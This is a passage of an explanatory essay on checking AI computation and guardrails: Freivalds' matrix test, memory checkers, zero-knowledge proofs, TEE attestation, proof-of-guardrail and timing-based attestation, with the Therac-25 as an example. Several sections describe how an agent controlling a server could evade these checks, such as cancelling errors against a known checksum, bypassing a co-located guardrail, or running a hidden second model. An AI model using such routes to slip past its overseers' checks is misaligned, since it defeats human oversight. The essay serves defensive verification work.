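- If P gives a wrong answer on I, the checker answers "buggy" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

With k = 20, either kind of mistake happens at most about once in a million checks. If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the definition allows either verdict.

The checker may assume only that P finishes on every input and that P is a fixed program that answers the same question in the same way each time. P can be faulty in any other way. Kompella and Adleman point out that such a checker tests the software, the operating system and the hardware all at once, because it looks only at the answers. But the definition assumes that the checker itself is correct, so the checker needs a processor and some memory that work.

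A second correct program for the same problem would meet both conditions, but it would run no faster than the first. Kompella and Adleman therefore also require a useful checker's running time to grow more slowly than that of any program that solves the problem. Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Spot-Checkers* that a checker faster than every correct algorithm must differ from all of them. This difference is useful because running P again would repeat any programming mistake in it.

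Kompella and Adleman's example is raising *a* to the power *b* and keeping the remainder after dividing by *m*, a calculation that RSA encryption depends on. Since *a*ᵇ × *a*ᶠ = *a*ᵇ⁺ᶠ, the checker can pick a random *f*, have P compute the remainders for all three powers, and test whether the product of the first two leaves the same remainder as the third. For example, if *a* = 3, *b* = 5 and *m* = 7, the right answer is 5, but suppose P returns 4. If the checker picks *f* = 2, P correctly returns 2 for 3² and 3 for 3⁷. But 4 × 2 leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 3, which shows that at least one of P's answers is wrong.

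A program that consistently used the wrong base would pass this test, so the checker also works out a few easy powers itself and builds up from them. The number of multiplications it does grows with log log *b*, while the number needed by the fastest known way of computing the answer grows with log *b*. For a 2,048-bit exponent, these logarithms are about 11 and 2,048, although the checker repeats its tests many times, which removes much of the difference.

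### How can a small processor check a large matrix product?

Most of a large neural network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check it. Suppose a GPU has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and returned C. Computing C the usual way takes *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*, which takes three matrix-column products of *n*² multiplications each.

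Let A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], and suppose the GPU returns C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]], where the last entry should be 50. There are four possible columns:

| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

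Two of the four vectors *r* expose the error. For any wrong product, at least half of the possible vectors do, and a correct product always passes. If C is wrong, the error matrix D = C − AB has at least one nonzero entry *d*. With the other elements of *r* fixed, switching the element that multiplies *d* from 0 to 1 changes one entry of D*r* by *d*, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two choices.

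Each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, so twenty independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. For *n* = 4,096, the full product takes 69 billion multiplications. One trial takes 50 million, about 1/1,365 as many, and twenty trials take about 1/68 as many.

Drawing the elements of *r* from a larger set makes one trial enough. UC Davis' *Lecture 10* describes a version that uses random numbers between 0 and 1. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on handing a language model's arithmetic to an untrusted machine, gives a version for a *finite field*, a number system that wraps round at a fixed size like the hours on a clock. In that version, one trial misses a wrong product with probability at most one divided by the size of the field, which is one in two billion for a field of two billion numbers.

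The checker needs very little memory of its own. It can read the three matrices from shared memory one row at a time and keep only *r* and B*r*. At *n* = 4,096, these take about 33 kilobytes, while the matrices take about 100 megabytes at two bytes per entry.

When a language model writes one word at a time for one customer, it mostly multiplies a matrix by a single column. *Maverick* notes that Freivalds' test then saves little, because it takes about as much work as the multiplication itself. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggest that checkers prepare and store random numbers in advance, which helps here because a model's weights stay the same between uses. For a weight matrix W, the checker could multiply a secret random row *r* by W once and store the result. When the GPU later reports that W*b* = *c*, the checker compares (*r*W)*b* with *rc*.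 At *n* = 4,096, this takes 8,192 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million.

### Why does the randomness have to be private?

Freivalds' guarantee no longer holds if whoever produces C already knows *r*. If an agent controls the GPU and knows that the checker will use *r* = (1, 1), it can return [[19, 22], [44, 49]]. Both entries in the second row are wrong, but they still add up to 93, so the product passes. Using several known columns doesn't help much, because with fewer than *n* of them, some wrong product always passes every check.

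The checksum in ByteDance's Aegis is Freivalds' test with every element of *r* set to 1, so the column is known in advance. This works for accidental faults, because a single wrong entry always changes a row total and a defective circuit is unlikely to produce two errors that cancel. An agent that knows the column could choose errors that cancel, so a checker meant to catch an agent has to keep the column secret.

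The secret doesn't have to be kept for long, though. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a protected verifier that freezes its copy of C before deriving the random columns. Once C can no longer change, it doesn't matter who learns *r*. The design also ties A, B and C to stored records, because otherwise a program could have one product checked and then use another. By contrast, a stored row of the kind Wasserman and Blum's suggestion allows has to stay secret for as long as the checker uses it. On a shared processor, that includes keeping it from leaking through a timing channel.

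On the bank's server, a checker could run on the main processor without a GPU of its own. It would copy C out of the GPU's memory, draw *r* and run the test. The GPU must not be able to read *r* or change the copy, so the bank would depend on the IOMMU to limit which parts of main memory the GPU can reach.

A checker would struggle to test every product. If a GPU did a thousand trillion multiplications a second, all on matrices of this size, a checker that ran one trial on each product would have to do 0.7 trillion a second, which good server processors can manage. But it would also have to read about 1.5 terabytes a second, more than twenty times what the usual link between a GPU and a main processor carries. The checker could instead test a random sample of products, chosen after the GPU has committed to its results. For small matrices, reading accounts for so much of the time that the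 check may take longer than doing the multiplication on protected hardware. The check was switched off in every evaluated configuration of the protected verifier.

### What happens when the GPU rounds?

Rounding can make a correct product fail Freivalds' test, just as it affects Aegis's checksum. The checker can allow for a small difference, but an opponent can then hide small changes within that allowance. These changes sometimes matter. For example, if the bank refuses every score below 0.6, changing an applicant's score from 0.601 to 0.599 means they are refused a loan.

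The other option is to run the model on whole numbers, which give the same total in whatever order they are added. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a proposal for verifying neural networks on untrusted machines, verifies the exact product and the rounding separately. Checking a rounding step is simple in principle. If a program rounds 1,247 down to 12 hundreds, the checker confirms that the remainder, 47, is between 0 and 99.

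### Can a small memory guard a large one?

Testing a product helps little if something alters it in shared memory a moment later. The bank's audit log has the same problem over months. *Checking the correctness of memories* (Blum, Evans and colleagues, 1991) studies a checker that has a small reliable memory and must store everything else in a large memory that an adversary controls. The checker sits between a program and the large memory. Each time the program reads a location, the checker must either return what the program last wrote there or report a fault.

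If the checker only stores a code beside each record, the adversary can put back an old record together with its old code. A *hash tree* solves this. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same code. For a log with four records, the checker hashes each record, then hashes the first two codes together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into one code, the *root*. It keeps only the root, which typically takes 32 bytes, and leaves everything else in the large memory.

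To read entry 3, the checker fetches that entry, the code of entry 4 and the combined code of entries 1 and 2. It recalculates the root from these and compares the result with its own copy. If an administrator has changed entry 3, the two roots differ, even if the administrator has also recalculated every code in the large memory.

Each read from a log of *n* entries needs about log₂ *n* codes, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 per read. Guarding all 2 TB of the server's main memory in 64-byte pieces would take about 35 codes for each piece a program reads, which would greatly slow ordinary work.

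*Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, by Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa, shows the limit on how far this burden can be reduced. Blum and colleagues had two methods for checking *n* bits of memory. The first uses cryptography and needs a private memory only about the size of a cryptographic key, and the number of extra steps grows with log *n*. The second uses no cryptography and takes roughly *n*/*p* steps for each request with a private memory of *p* bits, so guarding a million bits with a thousand private ones takes about a thousand steps. Later research showed that no method without cryptography can do substantially better than the second.

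Boyle and colleagues settled the question for checkers that do use it. If a checker accesses the large memory *q* times for each request, then

p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q),

where O(*q*) means at most some constant times *q*. Unless the private memory is nearly as large as the one it guards, *q* has to grow at least as fast as log *n* / log log *n*. They also describe a checker that achieves this rate. The ratio is about 4.6 for a million entries and 7.5 for a trillion, leaving constants aside, so the overhead never goes away but grows very slowly.

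A bank writes to its log all day and seldom reads it, so it might accept slow reads in return for quick writes. *How Efficient can Memory Checking be?* shows how to make that trade. In one setting for a million entries, a write takes about 4 steps and a read about 128, again ignoring constants. Boyle and colleagues prove a limit on the opposite trade: if reads take a fixed number of steps, the number of steps per write must grow as a power of *n*.

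Checking in batches takes even fewer steps. An *offline* checker reports whether anything went wrong only after a series of requests, and on average it takes a fixed number of steps per request, however large the memory. This method would suit an inspector who reviews the log once a month. The filter can't use an offline checker, because the refusals have already gone out by the end of the batch.

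Boyle and colleagues' checker needs a private memory that the adversary can read but not change, so a timing channel would not weaken this kind of checker. On a machine where seL4's proofs hold, the checker could keep its root in the same memory chips as the agent's data, because those proofs cover integrity.

The bank can also send the root to the regulator every evening. Nobody at the bank could then change that day's log without creating a mismatch with the 32-byte root in the regulator's files. This partly answers the authority version of the critics' argument, and it doesn't require a second server at the bank. But the bank could still leave an event out of the log before sending the root. A memory checker confirms that a program reads back what it wrote, so it won't detect a fault that changed an applicant's income before the program wrote it.

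### Can the bank prove a score without showing its model?

An outside auditor would need the loan model's weights to run Freivalds' test, and the bank may not want to hand them over. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that publishing a *commitment*, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, is not enough for this test. The auditor would need either the weights or another kind of proof.

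A *succinct proof* is a short piece of data that convinces a checker that somebody carried out a long calculation correctly. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the checker without revealing anything else about the secret data involved. In *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), Silvio Micali showed that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a succinct proof of its correctness. Proofs of incorrect results may exist, but finding one would take more computing power than anybody has.

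The bank would prove a statement such as "the model with this commitment, given this application, returns this score." The regulator would record the commitment when it approved the model. The bank could then produce its proofs on the same server that runs the model. A server that is faulty or has been taken over by an agent may fail to produce a valid proof, but it cannot feasibly produce one for a false statement. Anyone can check the proof on a machine they trust.

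Many of these systems use the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a claim about a single value. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, so the protocol suits neural networks. Take the function f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, and add up its values where x and y are each 0 or 1. The total is 1 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 11. The bank can convince a checker of this as follows:

1. The bank states the total, 11, and sends g(x) = f(x, 0) + f(x, 1), which is 2 + 7x.
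2. The checker confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11. It then picks a random value for x, say 5, and works out g(5) = 37.
3. The bank sends h(y) = f(5, y), which is 11 + 15y. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 11 + 26 = 37, picks a random value for y, say 4, and works out h(4) = 71.
4. The checker calculates f(5, 4) for itself and gets 71.

If the bank had stated a total of 12, it would have had to send a false g, such as 2 + 8x, which agrees with the true g only at x = 0. At x = 5 the false g gives 42 instead of 37, so the bank has to send a false h as well, and the checker will very probably catch it in the last step. The protocol saves work when the sum is large. A sum over 30 variables has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only 30 rounds. When f depends on secret weights, the bank supplies the last value itself, with a proof that the value matches the commitment.

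In sumcheck, as in Freivalds' test, the bank must not know the random numbers before it commits to its answers. Practical systems often get these numbers by hashing everything the bank has sent so far, so changing an answer changes the numbers too. The checker then has no secrets to keep, and an applicant, a regulator and a court can all check the same proof, even years apart.

### What do these proofs cost?

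The main objection to such proofs is the amount of computation they need. *Sable* (2026), which presents a new proof system for language models, says that earlier systems first handled convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images, and then language models with up to 13 billion parameters, in under fifteen minutes per inference. An essay from IFP, a Washington think tank, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI.

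If the loan model had 13 billion parameters and each proof took the full fifteen minutes, 10,000 applications a day would need about 104 machines producing proofs full time. One machine could prove 96 scores a day. If the bank altered 1% of a day's scores, and the regulator chose 96 at random after the bank had committed to all of them, the sample would include at least one altered score about 62% of the time. If this continued for a week, the chance of catching at least one would rise to about 99.9%. If the bank altered only five scores on a single day, the sample would probably miss all of them.

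*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the proving work by sampling within each calculation. It covers models from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to one with 70 billion parameters. Its method splits the model into chunks and can prove all of them, a random selection, or only those at the input and output. If a model has 80 chunks and the bank proves 8 at random, a false result in one chunk goes undetected nine times out of ten. If 44 scores each contain one such false result, the chance that all of them go undetected is below 1%.

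Sampling therefore works much better for a regulator, who wants to know whether the bank habitually cheats, than for an applicant, who wants to know about one score. Ergün and colleagues accept a similar weakness in their method for checking whether a list is sorted. The method looks up a few random items by binary search, which will almost certainly expose a badly sorted list but will probably miss a single item out of place.

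Rounding is also a bigger problem for proofs than for Freivalds' test. According to *Sable*, even the number of requests that the GPU handles together can change the results, and one different choice of word changes every word after it. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right result. *Sable* aims for this by using whole numbers in a field of about 2³¹ elements, which leaves little room for large totals. Adding up 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can give a total of 2²⁹, a quarter of the field's size, and a total that exceeded the field's size would wrap round and could make a wrong result look right. The bank would also have to use the whole-number version of its model for real decisions, because otherwise it would be proving a calculation that it hadn't used to decide any application.

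IFP's second reason for preferring special hardware is that there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that isn't grounded in hardware. (The essay recommends hardware that its author has also written a three-part report on.) This is a fair point about a filter or a log, but it applies much less to a proof, which somebody else can check on another machine whatever has happened to the bank's server.

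The bank could reduce the computation much further by proving what its rule engine did instead of what its model did. A rule that holds back any refusal without a reason takes very little arithmetic compared with a neural network. The regulator would then know that the approved rules had passed each score, but it would need another way to find out where the score came from.

### A correct run of the wrong program

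All these methods compare a calculation with a declared one, so they cannot show that the declared model is fair. A proof about one program also cannot show whether another program ran. *Seal, Then Sample* states that even if every chunk is proved, its proofs do not establish how much physical computation took place. For example, the bank could run a second, undeclared model that discards applications from certain streets before they reach the approved model. Every score the bank issued would still have a valid proof. An applicant from one of those streets would have no score and no proof, and unless the law entitled her to one, she might never learn that anything was missing.

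## Can a chip prove that the right checker ran on it?

A regulator who has a valid proof for every score still has to trust the bank about what else its server was running. She can't rely on the server's software to report this, because whoever controls the server can make its software report anything. With *attestation*, the chip itself records which software started and signs the record with a key that the bank's administrators can't read. The regulator then checks the signature on her own computer.

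### Measure, sign, check

The record consists of *measurements*. A measurement is a hash of a program, the same kind of short code that can guard an audit log. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a post by one of its fellows in June 2026 that describes the parts of the process. On the bank's server it would go roughly like this:

1. When the server powers on, the processor first runs code from its own read-only memory. This code measures the firmware before starting it. The firmware measures the next program, and so on up to the operating system and the filter.
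2. Each measurement goes into a special register that software can add to but not overwrite. The new value of the register is Hash(old value, latest measurement). An altered filter can't erase its own trace, because the register already includes its measurement when it starts.
3. The regulator sends a *nonce*, a random number that she uses only once. The chip puts the nonce and the register's value into a report and signs it. Certificates link the signing key to a secret that the manufacturer fused into that particular chip.
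4. The regulator checks that the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, that the nonce is hers (otherwise the bank could resend last month's report), and that the register's value matches the one she calculated from the approved software.

The regulator can do all of this without access to the bank's building. But the report only describes the software as it was when it started, so it wouldn't show if somebody took over Ubuntu and changed the filter in memory an hour later.

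### What does a TEE add?

A trusted execution environment protects a program while it runs. In the common design, the processor encrypts the program's data before sending it to main memory and keeps the key where no software can read it. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time. It can observe which addresses the program uses and when, but it can read the data only in encrypted form.

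Intel's early version, SGX, protected a single program written specially for it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so the bank could move its existing filter into one with few changes. The chip measures what it loads into the protected area. The filter's integrity then no longer depends on the Ubuntu system or the ordinary hypervisor outside that area, which removes tens of millions of lines of code from the trusted computing base.

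A TEE falls between logical and physical separation. The filter would still share a processor and power supplies with the model's serving program. Its only separate hardware would be a small protected part of the chip that holds keys and enforces the boundary. This would stop an AI agent that has taken over Ubuntu from rewriting the filter, so the bank could drop Dobrin and Chmiel's assumption that the host machine is trustworthy. The agent could still deny the filter processor time, which is harmless only if the filter fails closed.

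A TEE does not protect against a defective core. Facebook's core 59 would have returned the same 0 inside a protected virtual machine, and the chip would still have signed a valid report about the software that produced it.

The loan model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, outside the main processor's protected area. NVIDIA's H100, from the generation before the bank's GPUs, has a *confidential computing* mode that extends that protection to the GPU. The GPU uses its own identity key to sign a report containing a measurement of its firmware. The protected virtual machine checks this report, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU, and can send the report to the regulator together with the main processor's.

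This part of the technology is newer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) noted in *Attestable Audits* that it did not support several GPUs working together, and MIRI's post says that the largest models do not fit inside a single TEE. A 13-billion-parameter loan model would need about 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it would fit on one of the bank's 180 GB GPUs.

### A test that neither side can see

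Audits of private models have an awkward problem. The bank doesn't want to hand over its model, and the regulator doesn't want to hand over its test questions, because the bank could then train the model on them. Schnabl and colleagues solve this by bringing both into a TEE:

1. A fresh TEE starts from publicly known software and issues an attestation report that contains a new encryption key. Each side checks the report before sending anything.
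2. The bank encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the TEE can read them.
3. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. It then signs each answer together with the model's audit result.

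A regulator could use this to test the loan model on invented applicants without revealing them to the bank. The last step is just as useful, because it would show an applicant that the version that scored her had passed the test. It would also reveal whether an engineer had accidentally deployed the wrong version.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a TEE for rented cloud machines. These have no GPU, so the researchers used a fairly small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The table compares the enclave with ordinary processing on the same number of cores and with an uncompressed model on a GPU. (A token is a word or part of one.)

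| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and giving up the GPU multiplied it by about 22. Together, they multiplied it by 48. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 100-word explanation of a refusal would take more than a minute. The lower scores come mainly from compressing the model and reducing the amount of text it could take in, and have little to do with the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with confidential computing could cut the overhead to about five times, but they have not built one.

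An attested score is only as good as the test that produced it. If none of the auditor's invented applicants were self-employed, the chip would still sign the result. The TEE also doesn't help if the model behaves differently when it seems to be taking a test.

### Proof that a filter ran

Audits happen before a model goes into service, whereas the bank's filter has to look at every score. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, attest to a filter of that kind. They put a public guardrail into a wrapper program and load the wrapper into a TEE, which measures it. The developer's private agent comes in afterwards, and everything it reads or writes has to pass through the wrapper. For each message *x* and response *r*, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and a second code,

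d = Hash(x, r).

A user who has the message, the response and the guardrail's public code can check both without learning how the agent works.

At the bank, the second code would also let the loan officers' computers reject any score that arrived without a valid report, so an agent that bypassed the filter could not get its scores accepted. Because *d* covers the input, an applicant who kept a copy of her form could recalculate *d* herself. If a memory fault had changed her income before the model and the filter read it, her code would not match the bank's, and she could catch an error that no checker on the server could have detected.

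Jin and colleagues tried the system on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses software tools and answers messages for its owner. They changed a line of the guardrail in ten trials, a byte of the report in a hundred, and the response in another hundred, and verification detected the change every time. These trials show that the program works as designed, but they did not involve an attacker looking for a flaw in the design. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Signing a report took another 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 0.005 seconds. The rented machine cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as the smallest one that could run the agent without a TEE.

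Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails tested, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a standard set of conversations, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. Every unsafe response it missed would still have come with a valid proof that the guardrail had run. A dishonest developer can also practise against the guardrail, because its code has to be public for anyone to recognise its measurement. The paper gives the example of a financial news agent that learns to word false advice so that the guardrail passes it. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

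Their implementation has two further gaps. Llama Guard is itself a language model, and in the experiments it ran on an outside company's computers, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation therefore covered the wrapper but not Llama Guard. The agent also runs inside the same TEE as its guardrail, so if it can execute commands there, it may be able to bypass the guardrail. Dobrin and Chmiel raise this objection to controls that sit inside an agent's own process. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only text instructions as the private part, so that the agent brings no code of its own.

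### What can a correct report leave out?

Companies such as Apple, Google and WhatsApp already describe AI services that use protected virtual machines to keep customers' data hidden from the companies themselves. MIRI's post argues that a regulator could check such a service in almost the same way as a customer's app does, by requesting a report and comparing it with published code. This would be much cheaper than building a verification system from scratch and would let the regulator confirm that safety filters are in use without reading anyone's messages.

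But a report covers only what somebody decided to measure. The post cites an audit of WhatsApp's design in which the security company Trail of Bits stressed that settings outside the measurement can change what a program does. Suppose the bank's filter reads its minimum score of 0.6 from a settings file that loads after the measurement. An administrator could lower the minimum to 0.1 without changing the report. The remedy is to measure the settings too, or to have measured code refuse any settings that the regulator has not approved.

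A similar gap separates the source code the regulator reads from the machine code the chip measures. The regulator can connect the two if the build is *reproducible*, meaning that everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program. She can then compile the filter herself and compare hashes. Most software is not yet built this way.

The largest gap, which proofs of computation also leave, is that the hypervisor can start a second virtual machine while the first runs the approved model and sends valid reports. The second machine could run an undeclared model, and the filter could not inspect it, because the isolation that protects the filter also protects the second machine from the filter.

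This matters even more to governments that want to limit how much computing a rival uses for AI. The post gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. Diverting 1% of their capacity yields 10¹⁷ operations a second. At that rate, it takes a little over 100 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The post lists this accounting problem as having no settled solution, and most of the remedies it discusses use evidence from outside the chip, such as power meters.

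### Who holds the key, and who holds the chip?

Whether an attestation report can be trusted depends on its signing key. Someone who obtained a key, or got the manufacturer to certify a false one, could sign reports about software that had never run. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) argues that attestation with keys merely moves the trust to whoever installs them, and that a government might compel a manufacturer to hand them over. A European bank regulator may be content to trust Intel or NVIDIA, but two rival states probably would not both trust the manufacturer, especially if it were based in one of them.

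Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But the model and the test questions would then be inside every one of those TEEs, and a flaw in any of them could expose both.

Researchers have also broken the guarantees of the leading TEEs without the manufacturers' help. Some attacks need only software on the same machine. Manufacturers can often fix these with an update, so a report should include the firmware version, and the regulator has to reject old versions. Other attacks need physical access to the server, and some of these expose the keys. Chipmakers have generally replied that they designed TEEs to resist hostile software and don't promise to stop an attacker with access to the hardware.

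That reply is reasonable for the market they had in mind. A company that rents a cloud server wants protection from other customers and from a dishonest administrator at the cloud company, and cameras and locked cages deal with most other threats. The reply is much weaker when the chip's owner is the one being inspected. The bank's server is in the bank's own building, where staff can keep the cameras off, open the case and work on the server for months.

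Both AI prototypes avoided this difficulty because they ran on machines owned by Amazon, which was not the party being tested. A bank that rented its server could therefore give a regulator stronger evidence than a bank that owned one, even if both used the same software and chip design. The regulator would have to trust Amazon, but Amazon has no stake in whether the bank refuses loans unfairly.

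How much a break would harm the regulator depends on what leaks. If the bank read the TEE's memory, it would find the regulator's secret test questions, which it could use to prepare for the next audit. It would also find its own model, which it already has. If the bank extracted the signing key, the regulator could no longer trust any report from that chip.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues considered the hardest case, in which a state tries to hide what its AI chips are doing. Their working paper, led by RAND researchers and based partly on 18 interviews with experts, treats the chips' security features as one of six possible layers of verification. They think this layer gives the clearest view of how the chips are used, but warn of "severe security challenges" such as untrusted suppliers. They expect that states could probably get round it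 until much more research has been done. A bank is a far weaker opponent than a state, because it would need staff with rare skills who were willing to commit fraud and keep quiet about it. For many purposes, a regulator could reasonably treat an attestation from the bank's own server as good evidence.

### Could a stopwatch replace the key?

Some computer scientists have tried to do without keys by giving the suspect machine a task that it can finish on time only if it is running the right software.

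*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) is a well-known early version for an Intel processor. A second computer, called the dispatcher, sends the suspect machine a random number. A small program there has to calculate a checksum of its own instructions, reading them in an order that depends on the random number, and reply before a deadline. An altered program could calculate the checksum from a clean copy of the original kept elsewhere in memory, but redirecting the reads takes extra work in every round, so the answer would arrive late. Once the small program has passed, it hashes the program that the dispatcher is meant to verify, such as the bank's filter, and starts it with nothing else able to interrupt.

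The dispatcher has to demand enough rounds for the delay to show. Let *c* be the processor's speed, *a* the most time that an attacker could save in other ways, such as by having a faster network connection, and *o* the extra work per round. The number of rounds *n* must satisfy

n > c × a / o.

The test machine ran at 2.8 billion cycles a second. The researchers estimated that an attacker could save 0.2516 milliseconds but would need 0.6 extra cycles per round, so the extra work would outweigh the saving after about 1.2 million rounds. They used 2.5 million to be safe, and a run took about 49 milliseconds. In two-hour trials at two places on their network, the altered program missed the deadline every time. At one of the places, 5 of the 60 answers from the unaltered program were also late because of network delays.

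This method comes closer than any other to software verifying software, but it depends on several assumptions. The dispatcher has to know the exact model and speed of the processor. The machine must have only one processor and no way to get the answer from a faster computer. The small program must also be the fastest possible way to calculate the checksum, because anyone who found a faster one could use the time saved to cheat. Seshadri and colleagues could not prove that it was, and they found places where they could add a do-nothing instruction without slowing the program down.

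They also described an attack, using the processor's record of where things are in memory, that their version did not stop. *Pioneer and Virtualization* (2005), a blog post from the month the paper appeared, argued that VMware's virtual-machine software, already on sale, proved the system vulnerable. In *Conqueror*, which describes a later system of the same type, Martignoni, Paleari and Bruschi list both problems among Pioneer's limitations: researchers had found ways to defeat it, and it did not account for attackers who control a hypervisor.

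Gligor and Woo tried to replace the hope that nobody finds faster code with a proof. They treat everything in the machine's memory as the coefficients of one enormous polynomial, which the machine has to evaluate at a random point. If the memory held only the numbers 4, 2 and 5, and the random point were 3, the machine would work out

(4 × 3 + 2) × 3 + 5 = 47.

Changing the 2 to a 1 would give 44. This way of evaluating a polynomial, one multiplication and one addition at a time, is called Horner's rule. Gligor and Woo proved that, in a detailed mathematical model of a computer, no program can evaluate a polynomial in less time and memory. The full method also mixes in enough random numbers to fill the processor's registers, leaving no space there for malicious software. They calculate that, on a machine with 32-bit words and up to 16 processors and device controllers, malicious software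 would escape detection in one round of the test with a probability below one in eight million.

They call the result unconditional because it needs no secret keys and holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has. It still needs a trusted device attached to the machine, a source of true randomness, and correct specifications for every processor and controller inside. The processors and controllers must all run their tests at the same time, or one could help another cheat. Filling and checking the 512 MB of memory on a small board took nearly 700 seconds in a preliminary measurement, and the bank's server has about 4,000 times as much main memory. The bank could run such a test when it starts the server but could hardly run it between loan applications. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) uses similar polynomials on ordinary Arm hardware and reports that its prototype almost always detects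 even a single malicious instruction.

GPUs are harder to time because their manufacturers publish so little about how they work. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, worked out the instruction format of NVIDIA's A100 and wrote a checksum program that kept the whole chip busy. An unmodified run took 0.4941 seconds on average, and they set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds. When they added a single do-nothing instruction to the loop, the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just late enough to detect.

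That result came from a version without one of the system's main defences. To stop an attacker from running an altered copy elsewhere in memory, the program has to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs. When the researchers turned this on, the GPU reached only 75% of its top speed, which leaves idle time in which an attacker could hide extra work. They filled the idle time in another version, but the main processor then needed 8 to 39 minutes to compute the right answer. Ivanov and colleagues call this too long to be practical and think that the GPU's manufacturer, which knows the chip's details, could do better.

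None of these systems lets a machine verify itself, because a verifier that the suspect software cannot tamper with must send the challenge and time the response. In Pioneer, the verifier is another computer on the network. Gligor and Woo envisage a separate device on the machine's main internal connection. SAGE runs its verifier on the same server as the GPU, inside an Intel SGX enclave, so it still depends on a hardware TEE and the manufacturer's keys. It also depends on the GPU's driver being trustworthy.

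The bank could let the regulator plug a small computer into its server to send the challenges. But Pioneer relies on the hardware being unchanged, and the bank owns the server. The bank could install a faster processor than it declared, which would give an altered program enough time to answer before the deadline.

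## What do safety engineers in other industries require?

Engineers of medical machines, cars and aircraft worry mostly about accidents, because manufacturers seldom want their own protective equipment to fail. A bank that fits a faster processor to beat a timing test, by contrast, is trying to deceive its inspector. In two well-documented cases, one involving a radiotherapy machine and the other a car, protective functions shared a computer with what they were supposed to guard against.

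### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with an electron beam, which it could convert into X-rays to reach deeper tissue. Its Canadian manufacturer, AECL, sold it from late 1982. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical *interlocks* (devices that physically block an unsafe action) and independent circuits that monitored the beam. Both worked regardless of what the computer did. For the Therac-25, AECL decided that software could do much of this work and left out some of the hardware.

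In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she wanted "e" for electrons. She corrected the letter and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and a bug made it detect corrections only during the first part of that time. One task had already set the beam for X-rays, but another read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. No part of the software compared the two settings, and the screen showed "beam ready". The patient was due to receive 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, and he died five months after the accident.

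The Therac-20 had the same bug. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his machine blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual corrections on the console, and certain sequences triggered the bug. The protective circuits then kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as accidents provide, and it strongly supports protection that doesn't depend on the software. It supports physical separation less clearly, because the Therac-20's circuits monitored the beam itself, and a second computer running the same program on the same keystrokes could have made the same mistake. The software at Tyler had no check for mismatched settings, so what happened there doesn't show whether such a check would have worked.

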